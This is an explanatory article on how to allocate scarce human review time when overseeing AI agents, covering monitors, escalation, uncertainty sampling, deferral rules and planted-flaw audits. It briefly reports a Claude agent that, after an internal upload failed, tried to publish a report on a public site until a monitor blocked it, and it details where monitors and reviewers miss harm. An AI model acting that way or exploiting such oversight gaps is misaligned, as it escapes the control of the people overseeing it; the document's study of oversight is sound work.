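# How to spend scarce human review time in AI oversight: labeling, monitoring and escalation

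## What is triage of human attention, and why is it needed?

Triage of human attention means deciding which of an AI system's outputs and actions a person will check, and in what order. Hospitals use the word "triage" for sorting arriving patients by urgency. In AI oversight, the cases to sort are posts, answers and commands, and people never review most of them. The triage policy is the rule for sorting cases. The review budget is the number of cases people can review, or the minutes they can spend reviewing, in a given period.

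Such a rule is needed because reading everything AI agents produce would take too much of people's time. (An agent is a system that plans a task and carries it out in several steps, using software tools.) In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reported that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read what their agents wrote. The ratio is probably lower at most other companies for now, because Anthropic has rebuilt its work around agents.

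Social platforms ran into the problem earlier. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures for April to June 2023, which were 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts per reviewer per month, or about seven for every second of a 160-hour working month.

People who oversee agents don't try to review everything the agents do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, twelve of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers opted for efficient oversight over perfect oversight. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. This is in effect an informal triage policy, because code that fails a test gets a close look and code that passes may not.

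### Labeling, monitoring and escalation

Three jobs draw on the same review budget.

Labeling means collecting human judgments to train or test a model. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the independent researcher Turan took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labeled each one as safe, needing a person's approval, or to be blocked. Some were everyday but debatable, such as installing a software package. Others used encoding to hide a command to delete files. Turan then used the labels to measure how well an automated guard sorted the same actions. This showed how far people should trust the guard afterwards, though the labeling itself prevented no harm at the time.

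Monitoring means checking a running system's outputs and actions for harm. An automated system, called the monitor, first scores or flags cases, and people then review some of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A safety pipeline flagged sessions for review, and for May and June 2026 Anthropic had a model grade the flagged sessions for severity from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file rated 0, and deleting rows from a production database (the live records a business runs on) rated 7. A human reviewer can then open the highest-rated sessions and work out what went wrong, usually after any harm has already happened.

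Escalation is passing a live case to a person, or to a more senior person, for a decision. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The monitor blocked that step and asked the user what to do next. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes review points that a developer fixes in advance, for named actions, from requests that come up while the agents are running. A coordinating program then decides whether such a request reaches a person, which is also a form of triage.

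Time a reviewer spends on labeling, monitoring or escalation is unavailable for the other two, though a single judgment can sometimes serve more than one purpose. In content moderation, as Lykouris and Weng point out, a reviewer's verdict decides what happens to the post and also becomes training data for the model that picks later posts for review. The choice of which posts to review therefore affects what the model can recognize later.

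### Four triage policies

Uncertainty sampling sends human reviewers the cases on which a model is least confident. If the model estimates the probability of harm, these are usually the cases with estimates near the middle of the range. Lykouris and Weng describe a common version in content moderation. The platform removes posts that score above an upper threshold, keeps posts that score below a lower one, and sends the posts in between to reviewers.

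Risk-weighted flagging gives people the cases with the highest expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its size. Turan's scale assigns 50 penalty points to letting through an action from the "block" group and 5 to letting through one that only needed approval. An action with a 10% chance of belonging to the "block" group and a 90% chance of being safe therefore ranks the same as one that certainly needs approval.

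A random audit selects cases by chance, and every case has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. It requires no model and no theory about where the harm is. Because the auditor knows the probabilities, they can use the findings to make estimates about all cases, including those that looked harmless.

Disagreement routing sends human reviewers the cases where several models, or several runs of one model, give different answers, even if each answer has high confidence.

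These policies can treat the same case differently. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, and the company's monitor puts the chance of harm at 3%. Uncertainty sampling would skip this case because the monitor is confident. Risk-weighted flagging may well select it if the folder holds the only copy of the customer records. Disagreement routing would send it to a reviewer if a second monitor put the chance of harm at 90%. A random audit of 1% of actions has a 1% chance of selecting it, whatever the folder contains.

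### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and people have time to review 1,000. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful, is 0.1%.

If the company picks its 1,000 actions at random, reviewers will see about one harmful action a day, since 0.1% of 1,000 is one. On roughly 37% of days they will see none. Now suppose a monitor scores every action and reviewers take the 1,000 with the highest scores. If 80 of the 100 harmful actions are in that group, reviewers will see 80 a day. The remaining 20 are among the 99,000 actions that nobody reviews.

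Comparing the two results requires three more terms. The flag rate is the share of harmful cases that the triage policy sends to a person. Precision is the share of cases sent to a person that are harmful. A false alarm is a harmless case sent to a person.

| | Random review | Monitor's top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | about 1 | 80 |
| Flag rate | 1% | 80% |
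| Precision | 0.1% | 8% |
| False alarms | about 999 | 920 |
| Harmful actions nobody reviews | about 99 | 20 |

The monitor's 8% precision doesn't mean that it is broken, because even a flawless monitor would reach only 10% with 100 harmful actions to fill 1,000 review places. It sends reviewers only 920 of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 0.9%, but these false alarms still take up most of their day because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If the agents improved and took only 10 harmful actions a day, and the monitor still placed 80% of them in its top 1,000, precision would fall to 0.8%, and reviewers would go through 992 false alarms to find 8 harmful actions. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate and the review budget.

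The example does not account for reviewers who see a harmful action and fail to stop it. The reviewer catch rate is the share of harmful cases shown to reviewers that they recognize and stop, and the table does not include it.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees which 100 actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions again in the roles of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The reviewers were simulated and Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so the gap may well be smaller in ordinary work. Still, if a company's reviewers differed even half as much, its base rate would depend on who was reviewing.

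### Why more automation does not remove the question

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, argues that new automation changes the work people do rather than simply reducing it, which would also apply to having machines do more of the checking. This is the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s. The Anthropic figures are consistent with it. According to Wilmers and colleagues, employees responded to the large volume of output with "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents were doing and monitoring chains of agents.

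People also remain the main check in most deployed systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 such systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. So a better model does not automatically need less human review. Presumably it also matters whether a system's errors fall where reviewers are likely to look.

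People also need to understand the monitor's own mistakes. In an Anthropic test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the Claude Code monitor let 116 through. Human approvers did far worse, which is a good argument for having the monitor, but somebody still needs to understand those 116 misses. Anthropic could count them only because the dangerous commands were planted for the test. In live use, a company that reviews only the 1,000 actions the monitor ranks highest learns which of those are harmful and nothing about the rest, a bias called selective labels. The company in the worked example could find its 80 harmful actions every day without knowing whether it was missing 20 or 2,000.

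*Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, a June 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* report that language models had that year taken over about half of the human review requests at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Users' appeals usually still went to people, a triage policy that directs human attention to cases where someone has complained.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about whether the change has worked. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes employees who described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that wrongly take down posts, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Meta's figures are averages, so they could be correct even if moderation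 in some languages got worse. To find out, people would have to choose a sample of the decisions and reread it.

Sending people more cases doesn't solve the problem either. Turan argues that a guard that escalates five hundred actions a day may be less safe than one that escalates five, because every routine request uses up attention that reviewers will need for a dangerous one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), examines failures that include oversight saturating faster than humans can intervene.

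A more drastic proposal is to cap the number of agents. After OpenAI set some 10,000 agents on one mathematics problem, Davenport (2026) argued in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that large swarms should be illegal. A cap would certainly shrink the problem, but it probably wouldn't end it. Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to every employee hour is already within Davenport's limit, and its non-technical staff would still need half the week to read what their agents produce.

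## What makes one triage policy better than another?

Which triage policy is better depends on what the reviews are for. A review can improve the decision on the case being reviewed, produce a label that later improves the model, or add to an estimate of how often harm occurs. A policy that is excellent for one purpose can be poor for the others.

In the worked example, 80 of the monitor's top 1,000 actions were harmful, against about one in a random 1,000. Reviewing the top-ranked actions is therefore the better way to stop harm. A random audit catches little harm, but after a few months it would give the company a fair estimate of how much harm its agents do, which the top-ranked actions are a bad way to estimate.

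If the goal is to improve the monitor, different cases may be worth reviewing. A monitor that already recognizes database deletions will learn very little from another example, even if reviewing that example prevents a lot of damage. Labeling a harmless type of command that the monitor keeps misjudging could be more useful. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes active learning, which uses human labels to improve a model, from review, which uses human time to keep wrong answers from reaching users.

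With planning, one batch of reviews can both find rare errors and estimate overall performance. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends over-sampling rare but costly errors when testing document recognition software, then reweighting the results to account for each case's known chance of selection. If those chances were unknown, the extra rare cases would distort the estimate.

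### The value of a minute of review

Better decisions on live cases are the easiest of these benefits to put into a formula. Suppose a system will act on its automatic decision unless a person steps in. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong and L the loss if it is. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who corrects a wrong decision with probability r reduces this to p × L × (1 − r), so the review gains p × L × r. If it takes t minutes, then:

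value per minute = p × L × r / t

Reviewers use a fixed time budget well when they start with the cases worth the most per minute of review and work down until time runs out. If a reviewer spends a minute on a case worth 0.1 per minute while a case worth 0.5 per minute waits, moving that minute to the second case gains 0.4. Working in ranked order leaves no such swap to make.

In the example below, the automatic decision on case A is as likely to be wrong as right, but a mistake would do little harm. The decision on case B is probably right, but a mistake would do a hundred times as much harm.

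| | p | L | r | t (minutes) | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Case B, if easy to review | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Case B, if hard to review | 0.02 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |

If both cases are easy to review, B is worth four times as much as A. If B takes ten minutes and the reviewer corrects only half the errors in cases like it, A is worth five times as much per minute. In both situations, uncertainty sampling would pick A and risk-weighted flagging would pick B, because neither policy accounts for r or t.

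The swap argument has a gap because reviewers usually can't do part of a review. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes and the only cases waiting are A and the hard version of B. The ranking puts A first, which leaves nine minutes, too few for B. The reviewer gains 0.5 but could have gained 1 by reviewing B alone. Park and colleagues, who use almost the same formula, point out that finding the best set of cases exactly means solving a knapsack problem. The shortfall from simple ranking is never larger than the value of the first case that doesn't fit, so a team that reviews hundreds of short cases a day can probably ignore the shortfall.

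A more serious omission is that reviewers may turn a right decision into a wrong one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* allows for this by counting all errors that remain after review, including any the reviewers introduce. Under this model, review is worthwhile only if the chance that the automatic decision is right is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the error rate after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. Suppose reviewers leave 2% of cases wrong and each review costs $1. If an error costs $50, the company should review any decision less than 96% likely to be right. If an error costs $2, the cut-off drops to 48%. If the automatic decisions are already 99% right, review would raise the error rate from 1% to 2%, so it would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

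Review time is also partly a choice, since longer reviews usually catch more errors. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a queue in which each extra minute spent reviewing one draft delays the other tasks. In this model, the best review time is zero for drafts below a certain risk of error. Above that level, it rises with the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk justifies the same number of extra minutes.

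Comparisons between policies can depend heavily on review times and success rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food-aid program. It compares ordinary checks guided by risk alone with a combined approach that also has people check an AI system's flags. The risk-only approach cost a median of 8.0 times as much as the combined one when a flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when a flag took ten minutes. Raising the success rate of ordinary checks from 50% to 90% narrowed the gap to 2.5 times. The combined approach generally remained cheaper, but any single cost ratio depends on assumptions about reviewers.

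### Errors that reviewers can fix

Park and colleagues tested a ranking that takes r into account. They built a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and allowed 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by their estimated chance of being wrong. The other ranked them by that estimate multiplied by the severity of the suspected error and by how easily someone could correct it with the available evidence.

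Both queues were almost all wrong answers, about 142 out of 144 in the first and 144 in the second. But there was enough evidence to correct about 43 of the errors in the first queue and about 102 in the second. A company that counted only the errors in each queue would have missed this difference.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study had no human reviewers. The researchers set the ease of correction by hand for each type of error and used fixed rules to decide which corrections would succeed. When they raised all the ratings behind ease of correction by 0.2, the advantage disappeared.

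Despite the gain, the second queue left out every answer that overstated the scope of a finding, an error that is hard to correct from the evidence. The severity-weighted share of wrong answers left unreviewed rose from about 55% to 67%. That may be acceptable if reviewers can only correct answers. But a person overseeing an agent can usually block an action without knowing what the agent should have done instead. In that setting, r should reflect the chance that the reviewer recognizes the danger, and copying the correction-based ranking would be a mistake.

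### Opinions that change nothing

A reviewer may also know something the model doesn't without changing the decision. Suppose a radiologist's opinion raises the probability of disease from 5% to 20%, but the hospital treats patients only above 50%. The patient gets the same care with or without the opinion. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) therefore scores each case by estimating how much, on average, having the human's opinion before acting would improve the system's decision. In effect, the score estimates p × L × r as a single number.

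They tested it on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. An existing image classifier made the automatic decisions, and the votes of the other four radiologists served as the truth. For each pair, they ranked about 350 images without using the radiologist's answers. They then revealed the answers for the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% and measured how much the decisions improved.

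The table gives results for the setting where a missed disease and a false alarm are treated as equally bad. Each figure is the average increase in the share of correct decisions, in percentage points.

| Share of images reviewed | Ranked by decision value | Ranked by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 20.2 |

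The decision-value score did better at every budget, though uncertainty was already far better than chance. (How well uncertainty sampling does more generally is a separate matter, with a long and mixed record.)

The researchers then penalized a missed disease five times as heavily as a false alarm. At a 20% budget, the decision-value score gained 19.1 reward points per 100 images and uncertainty gained 14.9. A much simpler rule, which ranked images by how close they were to the new decision threshold, gained 18.9. Most of the benefit came from setting L correctly, and modeling the radiologist added little.

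When false alarms were instead weighted five times as heavily as missed diseases, the score had no advantage over the simpler rule. Both gained around 0.3 points per 100 images at every budget. The system now acted on a disease only if its estimated probability was at least five-sixths, and few images were near that threshold. For 18 of the 25 pairs, the radiologist's answer never changed the estimated best decision. Even among the 10% of images on which the radiologist and classifier disagreed most, review had no estimated value for an average of 97.4%.

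The gains were large partly because the classifier was weak. Random review of 5% of images raised accuracy by 1.8 points, which means a net correction for more than a third of the images reviewed. Few companies would deploy a monitor that inaccurate. In a broader test with six classifiers and eight radiologists, the advantage over selecting by uncertainty nearly disappeared at a 5% budget when both types of error were weighted equally, although it remained at larger budgets. The experiment also treated every review as equally long, so it provides no evidence about t.

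The value of L should be chosen carefully because it can completely change which images get reviewed. Shah and colleagues ranked images as if both errors were equally bad, then scored the results as if a missed disease were five times as bad as the other error. At budgets up to 20%, this ranking and the correct one selected entirely different images, and the wrong ranking had a lower average reward at every budget. Data about the model or the radiologists could not have revealed the mistake, because someone has to decide how bad each error is.

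### How much review does a reliability target require?

A company may start from a target instead of a budget and ask how much review it needs to meet that target. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues studied this question in *READY or Not* (2026), the source of the comparison of two systems with nearly equal accuracy. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and its confidence in percent. The policy accepted answers above a confidence cut-off and sent the rest to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

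The reliability of such an arrangement is:

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Accuracy matters on the answers that nobody checks, and this formula does not include the overall accuracy that a leaderboard shows. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time working alone, and it needed human review of 39.2% of cases to meet a target of 76% reliability with statistical confidence. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time alone, but needed review of only 29.6% of cases to meet the same target.

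The difference arose because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 stated higher confidence in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Chatrath and colleagues' figures imply that about 84% of the answers accepted without review were correct for Sonnet 5, and 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

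However, no clinician took part in the reviews. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, including the difficult ones that a good policy should send them. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right about 81% of the time, while Sonnet 5 needed only 68%. A company whose reviewers are right 75% of the time could therefore use Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.4. Better selection of cases allows for more human error, which may be as valuable as the review time it saves.

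The exact size of the 9.6-point gap is not very informative, because the share of cases needing review depends partly on which cut-offs are available. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had identical accuracy, and Qwen had the better confidence signal. Yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%, because the nearest cut-off available for Qwen overshot the target and gave 87% reliability. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

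### The end-to-end catch rate

For policies meant to stop harm, the most useful single measure is probably the end-to-end catch rate, the share of harmful actions that are stopped. If only people can stop harm, it equals the flag rate multiplied by the reviewer catch rate. Suppose a monitor sends 80% of harmful actions to reviewers, who stop 60% of those. The end-to-end catch rate is 48%. A second monitor sends only 70% of harmful actions, but with fewer false alarms and clearer explanations, and reviewers stop 80% of them. Its end-to-end catch rate is 56%, so a company that compared only the monitors' flag rates would choose the worse one.

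A monitor's overall accuracy is not very informative when most actions are harmless. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point.

The two rates also affect each other. To quantify the argument that routine escalations use up attention, Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Escalating every action meant that every dangerous action was flagged, but 39% of them still got through. When 72% of actions were escalated, only 22% of the dangerous ones got through. Because Turan chose the fatigue curve, the simulation shows that escalating fewer actions can stop more dangerous ones, but not how often this happens. Measured reviewer catch rates are a better guide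 where they exist.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, collects what is public about human review at AI companies. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. AI systems filter and summarize these, and people read about 50. A harmful transcript has to pass several automated steps before a person sees it. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts, the filter passes on half of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of the ones they see. Reviewers would then catch 36% of all harmful transcripts. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively test the AI summaries or the people who read them. OpenAI has described setting standards for reviewer reliability as a task for later.

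Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies building the most capable models measure the share of flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and report it to the government, publish it, or both. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and count how many went undetected. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

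Where testers plant flaws affects what the test measures. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known failures into the stream of requests that people approve. That would measure how often reviewers catch the failures, but it would miss any harm that never reaches the stream. Planting flaws across all activity tests the whole oversight process, though a company would need both tests to learn which stage had failed. Both tests probably overstate how well the company's oversight works because, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

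A triage policy also has to catch problems in time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report how long people take to review and fix a problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

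## When does it help to review the cases a model is least sure of?

Uncertainty sampling, which means reviewing the cases a model is least sure of, helps most when the model already handles most cases well and makes its mistakes mainly where its confidence is low. People first used it to reduce the amount of labeling needed, and now also use it to choose which live cases to send to a person. It can work well for one of these uses and fail for the other.

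### How the method works

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced the method for categories that are rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 texts will usually contain no examples of it. Their alternative was a loop:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labeled examples.
2. Use it to score every unlabeled text.
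3. Have a person label the few texts with scores closest to 50%.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels so far, and return to step 2.

An experiment with this loop used 319,463 news headlines and ten categories, each covering less than 0.5% of the headlines. Every run started with three examples of the category and added four labels per round, for a total of 999. In most cases, random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to produce an equally good classifier. In some cases, it needed 500 times as many labels as the loop.

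The 500-fold figure probably overstates the benefit. For six of the ten categories, the 999 chosen labels produced a better classifier than all 319,463 labels did. Lewis and Gale took this as a sign that their training method made poor use of large datasets, which put random sampling at a disadvantage. The classifier also stopped improving for a while when the three starting examples were unrepresentative.

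A third approach was to label the headlines most likely to belong to the category, much as a reviewer might open a monitor's top alerts. This did better than random sampling but clearly worse than uncertainty sampling. For stories about Burma, it scored 0.20 and uncertainty sampling scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect. A team that retrains its monitor only on alerts it has already reviewed may therefore be using a poor set of labels.

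### Three ways to score uncertainty

With two classes, the most uncertain case is simply the one closest to 50%. With three or more, there are several common scores:

- Least confidence is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class.
- Margin is the gap between the two most likely classes, so a small margin means high uncertainty.
- Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each class.

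Suppose an automated guard gives an agent's action a 50% chance of being safe, 40% of needing approval and 10% of needing to be blocked. Least confidence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the margin is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.36 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three classes. The table compares this action with a second one.

| | Safe / approval / block | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
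|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 50% / 40% / 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| Second action | 50% / 25% / 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The two actions tie on least confidence, the first ranks higher on margin, and the second ranks higher on entropy. None of these scores reflects that "block" is a much worse outcome than "approval".

The choice of uncertainty score may not matter much. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), least confidence and margin both finished at 63.4% accuracy, while random selection finished at 61.9%. Margin had reached 61.8% with three-quarters of the labels, so it nearly matched random selection's final accuracy with about a quarter fewer labels. That saving is useful but far smaller than a 500-fold reduction.

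### Deferring live cases to a person

At decision time, the system acts alone when its confidence is high and defers to a person when it is low. The cut-off is the one given earlier for deciding whether a review is worthwhile, 1 − e − c/L. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, e is zero, and the system should defer when its confidence is below:

1 − c/L

Chow's rule sends a case to review when the model's probability of error exceeds c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $50, the system should defer when its confidence is below 98%.

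The rule sets a standard for each decision but doesn't limit the workload. If a batch of harder cases arrives, more of them will fall below 98%, and the queue will grow. A company with a fixed review budget has to rank cases by confidence instead.

The rule changes when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose that letting through a harmful action costs $1,000, blocking a harmless one costs $10, and a review costs $1. The table shows expected costs at three probabilities of harm.

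| Chance of harm | Allow | Block | Review | Saved by reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.50 | $10.00 | $1 | nothing |
| 1% | $10.00 | $9.90 | $1 | $8.90 |
| 50% | $500.00 | $5.00 | $1 | $4.00 |

Review has a lower expected loss than allowing or blocking when the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 90%. It is worth most at around 1%, where allowing and blocking have about the same expected loss. At 50%, the system can block the action and lose little if it is wrong, so a policy that picks the cases closest to 50% would prioritize the wrong cases. Review is worth most near the point where the decision changes, which probably explains why, in the X-ray test by Shah and colleagues, ranking images by closeness to the decision threshold did nearly as well as estimating the decision value of each review.

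### When it saves labels

By 2018, researchers had tried uncertainty sampling on many datasets. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) compared the results using data efficiency, the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error rate divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs. Some earlier studies had reported gains of two, three or five times, while others had found no gain or worse results than random sampling.

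They then ran their own test on 21 datasets, using logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Each run began with 100 labeled examples chosen at random and continued until 1,000 were labeled. The savings depended strongly on how accurate the classifier could become. When its error rate after training on all the data was below 10%, data efficiency was at least three.

Their theoretical result is similar. Under some simplifying assumptions, and with a very large number of labels, data efficiency lies between 1/(4E) and 1/(2E), where E is the lowest error rate the classifier can approach. If E is 5%, uncertainty sampling needs a tenth to a fifth as many labels as random sampling. If E is 25%, it at best halves the number of labels and may save none. An accurate classifier is sure about most randomly chosen cases, so labeling them is largely a waste.

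Mussmann and Liang dropped 11 other datasets because logistic regression barely beat always guessing the most common class, so the 21 they kept don't represent all problems. Their result also suggests a limit for AI oversight. If reviewers disagree about which actions are harmful, as Turan's simulated reviewers did, no classifier can reach a low error rate against their labels, and the reduction in labeling will probably be small.

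### When random choice does better

Reviewing the cases a model is least sure of isn't guaranteed to reduce the number of labels needed, even when every label is correct. In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Tifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023) studied problems in which each case has more features than the team has labels. They used 15 datasets with more than 100 features each and removed the examples that a linear classifier got wrong, to rule out label noise as a cause. They started with six labels and tried labeling budgets of up to a quarter of the number of features.

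On most of the datasets, random selection was more likely than uncertainty sampling to give the lower error over a broad range of these budgets. Uncertainty sampling did even worse when the researchers used the best possible decision boundary to select cases, so a poor first classifier doesn't explain the result either.

Cases near the boundary look almost alike on the relevant features but differ widely on irrelevant ones, so a classifier with few labels can end up using the irrelevant features to separate them. Random sampling also includes clear-cut cases, which make the relevant features easier to identify. A team that trains a small monitor on a few hundred labels could easily have this problem, because language models typically represent a text with thousands of numbers.

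*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found a different cause in a task where models answer questions about images. It tested eight selection methods with five models and four datasets, and the methods generally failed to beat random choice. The models couldn't learn roughly 25–30% of the examples. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's hood stands for. The models stayed uncertain about these questions however many labels they received, so the selection methods kept choosing them.

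Removing the hardest examples restored much of the benefit of uncertainty sampling. According to *Why Active Learning Fails*, a summary of the study, one model needed 120,000 labels to reach 50% accuracy, whether the researchers chose them by least confidence or at random. After they removed the hardest half of the pool, the model needed 50,000 labels chosen by least confidence or 70,000 chosen at random. In the best cases, uncertainty sampling became two to three times as efficient as random choice. But the researchers found the hard examples by training on the whole labeled pool, which a team trying to save labels can't do.

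These outliers are a problem for labeling but not necessarily for live decisions. A person can read the word on the side of a car even if the model will never learn to, so deferring that question to them is a good use of review time. Deferring doesn't help when a question has several correct answers, such as what is on a shelf that holds many objects.

One possible remedy is to choose a small share of the cases at random, say 10%, and the rest by uncertainty. Tifrea and colleagues tested mixtures of the two, and choosing every case at random still did better at many of the small budgets. A 10% random share is therefore unlikely to fix uncertainty sampling when labels are very scarce.

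The random share also helps measure the classifier's accuracy. Lewis and Gale pointed out that labels chosen for their uncertainty can't directly show how good the classifier is or when to stop labeling. If 100 of 1,000 labels come from a random sample, those 100 can be used to estimate accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

### Preference labels and expert labels

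More recent work on language models is also mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. Developers use these labels to train models to be more helpful or less harmful. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave negligible improvements over choosing pairs at random. The researchers suggest that a strong model already produces a varied set of answers, so a random sample is hard to improve on. The tests used automated judges instead of people, so human labels might still show a larger difference.

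Google has reported a much better result with expert labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method for finding ads that break the company's rules, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large set of ads. Software then groups similar ads and finds pairs that are close together but have opposite labels. Experts judge these pairs, and the team uses some of their judgments to retrain the model and the rest to test it.

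The study compared models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with models trained on 250 to 450 expert labels. The scores below measure agreement with experts, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Smaller model, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
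| Larger model, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved a lot with a tiny fraction of the labels, but it stayed well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was about 0.8. The smaller model did about as well as before with far fewer labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing the right ads. The crowd workers' labels agreed only moderately with the experts', at 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The expert set also contained about 40% rule-breaking ads, compared with 5% in the crowd set. Training a third group of models on a few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have separated the effect of selection from that of better labels. Without this comparison, the experiment is good evidence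 for using experts but weaker evidence for uncertainty sampling.

### How well does stated confidence match accuracy?

Deferral depends on two properties of a model's confidence. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average, so answers with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to review.

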